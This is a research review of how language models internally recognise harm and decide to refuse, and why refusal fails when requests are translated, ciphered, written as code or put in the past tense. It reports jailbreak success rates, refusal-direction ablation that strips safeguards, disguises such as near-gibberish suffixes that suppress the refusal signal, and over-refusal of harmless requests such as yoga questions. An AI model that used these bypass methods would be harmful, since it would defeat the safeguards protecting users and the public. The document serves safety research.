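# Where in a language model safety behaviour should sit to survive changes in how a request is written

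## How a language model turns a request into a refusal

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions, and part of this training teaches it to refuse some requests. For example, a user who asks for help with a burglary normally gets a short apology instead of help.

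A user can change a request's surface form, meaning its language, script, wording or encoding, without changing what the request asks for. Suppose three people want the same burglary plan, and one asks in English, another in Swahili and the third in program code. A capable model can often explain what all three want, and yet refuse the English version and answer one of the others.

This is odd, because a model that can explain the Swahili request has extracted its content, and the content is what makes it harmful. Some step between reading and answering must depend on the request's form. If nearly every step does, developers have to repeat safety training for each language, script and cipher that users might try, and they can never cover them all. If instead the network represents the different forms similarly at some point, developers could train or monitor that point once.

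### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model cuts text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and represents each token by a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises in turn. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, describe the arrangement in Llama-2, a family of open models from the company Meta. The smallest version has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, the largest 80 layers and 8,192 numbers. The list that represents a token after a given layer is the token's hidden state. Writing $h_i^{(j)}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ for the computation inside that layer,

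$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Each layer adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream, so information from an early layer can survive to the end. A token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only tokens at the end of a prompt can reflect the whole request. Depth is a layer's position in the stack, often given as a percentage, so layer 16 of 32 is at 50% depth.

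After the top layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, 32,000 of them in Llama-2. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A refusal is therefore ordinary output that begins with words such as "I cannot". Chat models insert a few fixed marker tokens between the user's text and the answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal at these markers, where the model has processed the full request but has not started its answer.

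Developers usually train a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on example answers and then applying reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. Neither method specifies which layers should produce the new behaviour. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training can change the model's output mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. "Deep" in their title refers to tokens, not layers. Refusals also start in similar ways. Gemma, a family of open models from Google, starts them with "I" so regularly that Arditi and colleagues could estimate the chance of a refusal from the probability of that token.

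### Three stages between request and refusal

A language model has to do at least three things to refuse a harmful request. It has to recognise harm, meaning that its hidden states come to differ between harmful and harmless requests. It has to turn that difference into a decision to refuse, a computation this report calls routing. And it has to write the refusal, by raising the probability of the right opening words, such as "I cannot", in the right language. These steps need not happen at the same depth in the network.

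*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of these stages. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, studied its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of 30 million "features", units that each mostly respond to one interpretable concept, and traced which features activate which. In one test, they asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together, which Haiku refuses to write because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Each substance is fine to use alone, so the model has to infer the danger from the combination.

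Lindsey and colleagues found the same order across many requests. Features for particular harms, which also respond to ordinary text on those subjects, feed into features for harmful requests in general, which feed into refusal features deeper in the model. The researchers suggest that the network learns many separate categories of harm while it trains on ordinary text, and that later fine-tuning connects these categories to each other and to refusal. The feature sets they derived from ordinary text alone support this, since those sets contained very few refusal features. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also describes a substitute for the model, so each traced path is a hypothesis until an experiment on the model itself confirms it.

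In one case the researchers traced, a request for weapon instructions disguised the dangerous word. Haiku wrote the word out at the start of its reply, began to answer, and refused only after a sentence. The tracing indicated that features for the weapon and for a how-to question were active, but that the network had not combined them into "asks how to make this weapon". When the researchers switched on a feature for the combined idea by hand, the harmful-request features came on and the model could refuse at once. Boosting features for the weapon in general never made refusal the most likely outcome. Recognition had therefore failed while routing still worked, and counting refusals alone could not have shown which stage had failed.

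### Three hypotheses about surface form

Every stage may depend on the form of the request. The network would then have learned to refuse harmful requests in English, while a separate, weaker mechanism, or none, would handle those in Swahili. At the other extreme, perhaps no stage depends on form, except that a refusal in Swahili is written in Swahili. Refusal would then fail only when the model cannot understand the request. Between these extremes, recognition may be shared across forms while routing is not. The network would then detect the harm in the Swahili request, but safety training would have connected that signal to refusal mainly for English.

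Probing and steering experiments can separate these hypotheses. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's hidden states. Steering means changing the hidden states along a chosen direction and observing how the model then behaves.

| Hypothesis | Harm probe trained on English, applied to another form | Steering towards refusal, with a direction taken from English | Repair |
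|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage depends on form | Falls towards chance | Has little effect | Safety training in each form |
| No stage depends on form | Works wherever the model can make out the request | Works as in English | Better comprehension of the form |
| Recognition is shared, routing is not | Works, even on requests that the model answers | Restores refusal | Connecting the existing harm signal to refusal |

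The answer may depend on how the request is written, because recognising a request in a language the model reads fairly well is very different from recognising one in a cipher it has to decode letter by letter.

### Shared meaning in the middle layers

A model can recognise the same request in different forms by a shared mechanism only if it represents meaning in a common way somewhere in the network. Wendler and colleagues tested for this in Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They gave it small tasks with one obvious answer, such as translating the French word for "flower" into Chinese. They then used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from hidden state to token probabilities at every layer. The results were close to random in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English word "flower"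 rose sharply, although nothing in the task was in English. The probability of the Chinese word overtook it later and rose sharply only in the last five layers.

Wendler and colleagues concluded from the geometry of the hidden states that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that isn't specific to any language but is closer to English than to other languages. This description is more cautious than internal "English-thinking", the term *LinguaMap* (2026) uses in its review of this literature, and it doesn't imply that the model translates into English, thinks, and translates back.

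Their tasks involved single words. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested natural sentences, using 5,260 professionally translated English–Chinese pairs. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two hidden states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and subtracted the similarity of unrelated sentences. Translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for two models trained mostly on English, one trained mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. The tendency towards English depended on training. When the mostly Chinese model read English, its middle layers leaned towards Chinese, and in BLOOM no language stood out. Program code showed a similar pattern. Llama-3's middle layers were often closest to English words for what the code was about to do.

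Lindsey and colleagues reached the same conclusion by tracing features. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the computation, 20 were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. On longer passages and their translations, the overlap in active features was low in the first and last layers and high in between. The overlap was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages that do not share an alphabet.

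*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained on different mixtures of English and other languages formed shared representations even when no language was dominant. This suggests that shared representations in the middle layers are not simply a by-product of English dominance, which might have made them weak for languages far from English. A small set of features in the final layers controlled the output language.

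This makes it unlikely that recognition starts from scratch in every language. But it is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because the texts were harmless, the languages were mostly widely used ones, and a cipher has no translated literature for a model to learn from. Even if the network represents meaning the same way across languages, routing could still depend on the language as well as the content. Later researchers identified the layer where grouping by meaning is strongest, which they call the semantic bottleneck, and have tried to train safety there.

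### Probes, directions and steering

To build a harm probe, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through a model, record the hidden states at one layer, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. They often score it by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

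Much of this research uses something simpler still. Take the average hidden state over the harmful requests, subtract the average over the harmless ones, and the result is an arrow from one group to the other:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $x^{(l)}(t)$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ for request $t$, taken at a fixed token position. This difference of means is a direction. It works as a crude probe, because a new hidden state that points further along $r$ looks more like the harmful group. It also allows steering. Researchers can add the direction at a layer, or delete whatever part of a hidden state lies along it:

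$$x' = x + r \qquad\qquad x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Arditi and colleagues set out the method in this form, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses it, with one change that matters. It averages over requests that the model refused and requests that it did not, instead of harmful and harmless ones. In plain English the two groupings nearly coincide, since chat models refuse almost everything harmful, and a direction built from either could stand for harm, for refusal or for a blend. They come apart when a model answers harmful requests, which is exactly what happens when the surface form changes.

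Steering is needed because a signal that a probe detects may have no effect on the model's output. The probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies harm in the training examples, such as violent vocabulary. Or the network may compute harmfulness at that layer but not use it afterwards. Wu and colleagues faced the same doubt about their shared space, which could have been a "vestigial byproduct" of training. To test this, they used English to intervene in the shared space, and this predictably changed the output even when the input was in another language or was another type of data.

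Steering a network hard enough can make it do things it would never do unaided. Lindsey and colleagues had to set their "synonym" features to six times their natural strength. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes a related experiment that strengthened or weakened the weights of one layer at a time. Beyond a modest change, many layers stopped following their earlier trends. Successful steering shows what a direction can cause, which may be more than it ordinarily does, so an effect is stronger evidence when it comes from a small push than from a large one.

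### The first maps of safety in the network

Arditi and colleagues applied these tools to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference of means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every marker position after the request. They then picked the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal, provided that adding it induced refusal and removing it barely changed behaviour on harmless requests. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction found there might only block the word "I", which would interfere with how the model writes a refusal without showing how it decides to refuse.

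When Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction from each model, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions largely stopped refusing. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. This is strong causal evidence that refusal in these models depends on a single direction, though Arditi and colleagues allow that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their result was also in English, so it leaves open whether refusing a Swahili request would depend on the same direction.

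A smaller experiment in the same work did vary the wording. Certain strings of near-gibberish, added to the end of a harmful request, make a model comply. In the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, one such string lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of equal length left it high. The parts of the network that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. Arditi and colleagues contrast this with Zou and colleagues' earlier finding that such strings barely alter a model's representation of harmfulness. If both findings are right, the string suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely intact, as one would expect if different wordings share the mechanism that recognises harm but not the one that routes it to refusal. But this inference combines results for one string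 in one small model with another group's measurements.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and finds a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal). A single direction therefore remains a good description of what steering does, but it describes less well how the network represents different reasons for refusing.

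Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, argued that a few consecutive layers in the middle of a chat model are mainly responsible for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones. They compared the hidden states of pairs of requests at each layer. In the early layers, a normal and a malicious request were as similar as two normal ones, but in later layers the mixed pairs became less similar than the normal pairs. The pre-trained versions of the models, before safety training, showed no comparable gap.

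To find the edges of the region, they scaled the weights of candidate layers up or down and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Gahyun Baek's slides on the paper give the ranges as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3 8B, 6 to 14 in Llama-2 7B, 6 to 11 in Gemma 2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. The Llama-2 range ends at about 44% of depth, which is earlier than "middle" suggests and before the point at which Wendler and colleagues could first read a sensible answer from the same model. A network can sort a request by type before it has computed a reply, so the layers where harm becomes visible need not be those where a shared concept becomes readable.

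*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats the comparison and finds that the gap again widens in the middle layers. The exact boundaries of that range are less settled. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, the layer of Llama-3 whose weights most affected refusal was the 13th, just above the range that Li, Yao and colleagues gave.

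In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, a separate team, Li, Su and colleagues (2026), re-ran the whole procedure. The gap appeared consistently across ten datasets, but they could not reproduce the over-refusal test, and three datasets gave no single set of layers. They also checked three methods that look for safety in individual weights or neurons. For each method, they divided the number of components common to all ten regions by the number found in at least one. A score of 1 would mean that the choice of dataset made no difference. Most scores fell between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was as low as 0.01. They consider several possible explanations, including that the safety region is real but has no precise boundary, and that the relevant circuitry changes with the input.

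## How often refusal fails when the same request changes form

Researchers measure how much refusal depends on form by rewriting harmful requests without changing what they ask for, then finding the share that get a harmful answer. This share is the attack success rate. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's refusals.

Early studies reported very high failure rates. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated requests into languages with little training text, and for 79% of the requests at least one translation got a harmful answer from OpenAI's GPT-4. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, found ciphers that got past the same model's safety training almost 100% of the time in several subject areas. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *CodeAttack*, rewrote requests as program code and succeeded more than 80%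 of the time with every model they tested. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures don't show how large the problem is today.

### The MultiJail benchmark

Much of the later work on languages uses MultiJail, a test set that Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. It contains 315 harmful English prompts in 18 categories, which native speakers translated into nine other languages, for 3,150 prompts in all. The paper groups these nine languages by how much text is available in each. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese have the most; Arabic, Korean and Thai have less; and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese have the least. Because every request appears in every language, a model cannot score worse in Swahili because the Swahili requests cover more dangerous subjects.

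When Deng and colleagues put prompts directly to ChatGPT and GPT-4, harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four models of the time on a larger test set, XSafety, found a similar pattern, and concluded that English safety training carries over only partly to other languages.

MultiJail has flaws that affect its absolute rates. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had native speakers rate all 945 of its Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. The raters judged 40 of them poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. One translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into a question about warming one up, which a model should answer. An AI judge also rated 45 of the 315 English originals as benign or mostly harmless,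 including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Harmless originals matter little when comparing languages because they affect every language about equally, but a mistranslation affects only one language and can look like a safety gap there.

### Leading models in widely used languages

Zhang and colleagues ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. Each configuration paired a model from one of five families with a setting for how randomly it picks words. They collected ten answers to every prompt, because a model near the boundary between refusing and answering may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Across all ten languages, the attack success rate was 2.3–4.4% for Anthropic's Claude models, about 3% for DeepSeek, 4.2–6.6% for OpenAI's GPT models, 3.5–11.8% for Google's Gemini and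 5.3–28.1% for xAI's Grok. Many of these models were small and fast, so the figures don't show the best each company could do.

The GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier work would suggest. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most in English, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and only 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok gave fewer harmful answers in Bengali because it didn't understand the prompts. They found signs of incomprehension in just 2.2% of Grok's answers, and after they corrected for it, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than any of the low-resource languages. A similar number of configurations failed most in English on XSafety, so the result doesn't seem to come from MultiJail's prompts. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation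 of the mechanism, but the effect of language now depends heavily on who trained the model.

Developers' own safety reports give similar evidence for widely used languages. Anthropic published results by language for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected organisations in April 2026, and for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It measured how often each model responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones.

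| Language | Mythos Preview: harmful requests answered harmlessly | Mythos Preview: harmless requests refused | Opus 4.6: harmful requests answered harmlessly | Opus 4.6: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.64% | 0.03% | 98.37% | 0.39% |
| Arabic | 97.90% | 0.05% | 99.71% | 1.09% |
| Chinese | 97.53% | 0.08% | 99.36% | 0.57% |
| French | 97.78% | 0.04% | 99.16% | 0.61% |
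| Korean | 98.01% | 0.08% | 99.51% | 0.81% |
| Russian | 97.97% | 0.05% | 99.20% | 0.40% |
| Hindi | 98.06% | 0.06% | 99.59% | 1.11% |

Mythos Preview's rate of harmful answers differs by about half a percentage point across languages. Opus 4.6 did worst in English, where it gave harmful answers more than five times as often as in Arabic. Part of the reason may be that Opus 4.6 was more cautious outside English. It also refused harmless requests nearly three times as often in Arabic and Hindi as in English, which suggests a lower threshold for refusing, not a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

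These results cover only seven widely used languages, and Anthropic ran its harder set of harmful requests in English only. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, reports combined results for the same seven languages. The model answered 94.67% of harmful requests harmlessly with no extra instructions, and 99.53% with the instructions it gets in Anthropic's own chat product. A combined rate can conceal a higher failure rate in one language. If the seven languages had equal shares of the test and every failure without extra instructions fell in one of them, the model would have failed on 37% of the harmful requests in that language. The published rate can't rule this out, though nothing indicates that it happened, and Anthropic attributes most of the decline since its previous release to one subject, illegal drugs.

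Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports multilingual safety only as a change from the previous model, so readers can tell whether it improved but not how often it fails. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), an outside test, gives some idea of the failure rate for OpenAI. It varied which parts of a prompt were in English and which were in another language, such as Spanish or Chinese. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the time in all nine arrangements, while a model from Mistral varied more.

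The gap that researchers found in 2023 has nearly disappeared for the best closed models on plain requests in major languages. It is much less clear whether it has disappeared for languages such as Yoruba or Javanese, because few developers publish results for them.

### Open-weight models and low-resource languages

In a joint exercise led by Singapore, government AI safety institutes and related offices on five continents tested two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that the size of the gap depended on the type of harm. Safeguards were strongest against intellectual property violations and weakest against jailbreaks.

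The same exercise exposed a problem with how researchers count failures. Most studies use another language model as the judge, because having people read thousands of answers in ten languages is impractical. The institutes also had people annotate the answers, and used the human judgment where the two disagreed. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that the AI judge differed materially from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A measured difference of a few points between languages could therefore come from the judge.

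Gaps are larger in languages with less text. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested models on the same unsafe prompts in English and ten African languages. Refusal rates were higher in English and low in most of the African languages, with Amharic and Swahili among the few exceptions. Some of the apparent gap came from missed refusals, because the researchers counted more refusals in the African languages when they replaced a standard refusal detector with one they had built. The new detector may have found more partly because it could process long answers to the end.

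Open-weight models also differ greatly in how often attacks in low-resource languages succeed. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), the average attack success rate in these languages ranged from 1.16% for the safest of seven models to 37.22% for the least safe, with Meta's Llama-3.1 8B at 18.49%.

Safety tests cover few languages for both kinds of model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety tests include 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that research on language model safety is still centred on English. Tests for single languages have begun to fill the gaps. For example, *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) measures how well refusal carries over from English to Somali in open-weight models, using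 plain requests that were not tuned to get past a safeguard.

The Forum's brief raises a further difficulty, because commercial chat products often surround the model with separate classifiers that block harmful requests or answers. When such a product fails in another language, it is unclear whether the model, the classifiers, or both failed. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without the company's additional safeguards, so the results describe the model alone, which is what matters for finding where in the network refusal breaks down.

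### Changing only the wording

Refusal can also fail when a request is reworded in English. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rewrote harmful requests to ask how people did something in the past. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests. When each request was tried in up to 20 past-tense versions, at least one version worked for 88% of the requests.

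Putting a request in the past tense is the mildest change of form that researchers have studied closely. It is also one of the most informative, because GPT-4o clearly understood the past tense. The 88% counts success across several rewordings, so it is higher than the rate for a single one. The past tense also changes more than form, since it makes a request resemble a history question, and most history questions are harmless. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the future tense worked less well, which is consistent with this, because a question about the future doesn't resemble a history question. Still, the user can receive the same information either way, so a model that based refusals on what an answer would enable should have refused both the original and the past-tense version.

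Newer models are harder to get past by rewording a request. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra on requests that other AI models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Half came from a model whose output OpenAI had kept out of training, to check that Astra could resist attacks it hadn't been trained on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused at high rates across these tests and was much more resistant than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

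In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a simulated user asked first for invented personalities to test a customer-service program, then for convincing fake social media accounts, and then for much the same thing in academic language. The model replied that this was the same request "rephrased a third time" and refused. This shows that a current model can compare requests by content when their wording differs, though one conversation can't establish how often it does. The ability isn't reliable. Anthropic found Fable 5.1's model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For instance, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. Putting a request in the past tense frames it in a similar way.

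### Missing safety training or missing comprehension

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that failures like these result from what they called mismatched generalization. A model acquires its abilities in pretraining, from text that includes many languages, program code and unusual encodings. Safety training uses far fewer examples, in far fewer forms, so the model can carry out requests in forms in which it never learned to refuse. This explanation fits the Frontier Model Forum's statement that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of widely used ones.

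The rival explanation is that the model understands enough of the request to write on its topic but misses the word or combination of ideas that makes the request harmful. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed in roughly this way on the disguised weapon request that Lindsey and colleagues traced.

The model could understand the past-tense requests perfectly well, so its failure to refuse them counts against partial understanding as a general explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that adding past-tense examples to a model's fine-tuning data could prevent the failure, as one would expect if the safety training had not covered the past tense.

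*The Language Barrier* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers translated a standard set of safety training data into several languages and trained a model on each version. Training in high-resource languages made the model less harmful and better at following instructions, but training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement. Because supplying the missing safety training didn't solve the problem, the obstacle probably lay in what the model had learned of those languages during pretraining. The model dates from 2024 or earlier, and one that handles low-resource languages such as Swahili better might respond differently.

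*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering harmless ones. This rules out a general breakdown in following instructions, which would have affected harmless requests too. The models may still have only half understood the requests, since a model that missed the harmful part would also answer both kinds. To find out whether the models missed the harm, researchers have to check whether the hidden states still register it.

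Zhang and colleagues tried to get further with behaviour alone. They borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty from a large table of right and wrong answers. For model $j$, prompt $i$ and language $L$, they set the probability of a safe answer to

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,(A_{jL} - D_{iL})\big), \qquad A_{jL} = \theta_j + \delta_{jL}, \qquad D_{iL} = \beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL}$$

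The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. $A_{jL}$ is how safe the model is in the language, which combines its general safety $\theta_j$ with an adjustment $\delta_{jL}$ for that language. $D_{iL}$ is how difficult the prompt is in the language, which combines how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English ($\beta_i$), the difficulty the language adds overall ($\gamma_L$), and the difficulty specific to this prompt in this language ($\tau_{iL}$). $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

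Zhang and colleagues found that much of the added difficulty was specific to particular prompts. If safety training had missed a language altogether, one might expect most of the difficulty to be general, and so to appear in $\gamma_L$. Even after allowing for each language's general effect, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The worst cases were concentrated in theft, property crime and weapons, and were less common for abstract subjects such as discrimination. Earlier research had found that models match physical concepts across languages less well than abstract ones. This suggests that models recognise certain ideas less well in certain languages, which is a very selective form of half-understanding.

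Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau_{iL}$, though a few severe mistranslations produced some of the largest values. Responses in low-resource languages also varied more when Zhang and colleagues repeated a prompt. A model with no tendency to refuse in Javanese would answer every time, so a mixture of refusals and answers suggests that the tendency is present but close to the threshold for refusing.

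Neither account predicts that Grok and DeepSeek would be least safe in English, the language that safety training presumably covers best. The two accounts are also hard for researchers outside a company to tell apart. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* suggests that the languages in pretraining could affect whether a model recognises harm, and those in safety training could affect whether it then refuses. To test this, researchers would need to know how much of each language went into each stage and vary the two amounts independently.

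Current evidence suggests that gaps in safety training explain failed refusals better than poor comprehension does when the model handles the form of the request well, as with English in another tense or a major language in a large model. When a small model is given a request in a language it handles poorly, poor comprehension probably contributes a good deal.

### How useful the harmful answers were

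A model that only partly understands a request should also answer it badly, so the quality of harmful answers helps explain why refusal failed and how dangerous the failure is. *The Language Barrier* found that answers in low-resource languages were more often harmful but also less relevant to the request. A high attack success rate in such a language can therefore overstate how much the answers would help a user.

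Larger models give better answers. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* scored the correctness of models' answers from 1 to 5. Llama 8B scored 4.48 in English and averaged 2.67 in low-resource languages, while the 70B version scored 4.80 and 4.01. When models knew little Swahili or Javanese, their poor answers gave some accidental protection. That protection shrinks as models learn these languages, so a failure to refuse matters more.

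The Frontier Model Forum argues that for the most serious risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, testers should measure how much an answer adds to what the user could have found otherwise. This requires a baseline, such as what someone can achieve with a web search in the same language, and the Forum lists building these baselines as future work. Researchers can therefore estimate how often refusal fails in most languages, but not how much harm the resulting answers would enable.

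## Requests written as program code, and the separate signals for harm and refusal

When a model answers a harmful request written as program code, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm without this triggering a refusal. To find out which, researchers have to measure the signals for harm and refusal separately. This is difficult with requests in plain English because the two signals nearly always occur together.

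Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, avoided much of this problem by reading hidden states at two different tokens. Other researchers have since used the same approach on requests disguised in several ways, including as program code.

### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

When Zhao and colleagues removed the marker tokens between the request and the answer, models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggested that refusal often forms at those markers. They therefore compared the hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last marker before the answer. Both can draw on the whole request, so the network could have represented the same things in both.

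The informative cases were plainly worded requests that the models handled wrongly, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues compared the hidden states for these mistakes with two clusters, one for harmful requests that the models refused and one for harmless requests that they answered. At the last token of the request, the mistakes grouped by harm, so a harmful request that the model answered lay closer to the harmful cluster. At the last marker, the mistakes grouped by the model's decision, so the same request lay closer to the answered cluster. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the request sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in every model.

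Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, confirmed this on 15 open models from four developers. They looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. A harm score that depends only on the request can't follow both models' decisions, so it gets 0 on the statistic they used. A model's own probability of starting with a refusal got 0.45. A harm score read at the last token of the request got 0.04, and the same score read at the last marker got 0.23. At the marker, the score began to follow the model's decision around 40–50% of the way through the network, which suggests that much of the routing happens at that token, from the middle layers upwards.

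### A question that reverses the meaning of "no"

The difference of means gives a harm direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Llama-2 the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.1, so they are nearly at right angles. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two do different things. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the clusters could have another explanation, which is that the network represents harm at the last marker too, but represents it incorrectly for the requests it handles wrongly.

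To separate the two directions, they set up a test in which a negative answer means that a request is harmless. After each request they added a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. The examples in Zhao and colleagues' conference slides show the pattern:

| Request | Without steering | After steering with the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
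|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (baking a cake) | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

Adding the harm direction makes a model refuse a harmless request, yet here it makes the model say "Certainly". A direction that only promoted certain words could not do both, so the harm direction probably changes how the model represents the request. The refusal direction pushes the model towards "No" even when that answer means calling a harmful request safe, so it seems to affect the wording of the reply more than any judgment about harm.

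A commenter on Zhao and colleagues' online write-up objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. One author replied that the refusal direction may produce refusal only shallowly, by making words that express refusal in the context more likely, and that when the question doesn't prescribe the two answers, a steered model sometimes declines to respond and sometimes says something like "No". The test is therefore better evidence that the harm direction represents harm than that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse.

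Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm direction can vary between risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for many specific harms fed into shared features for refusal. A single harm direction therefore averages over several kinds of harm and may work poorly for some of them.

### Disguises that leave the harm signal in place

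Zhao and colleagues measured the two signals separately in disguised requests that succeeded. The disguises were persuasion, prompt templates and strings of near-gibberish added to the end of the request. The refusal signal dropped to the level of requests that models answer. The harm signal stayed high for some of the disguised requests, so in those cases the model had detected the harm but this had not triggered a refusal.

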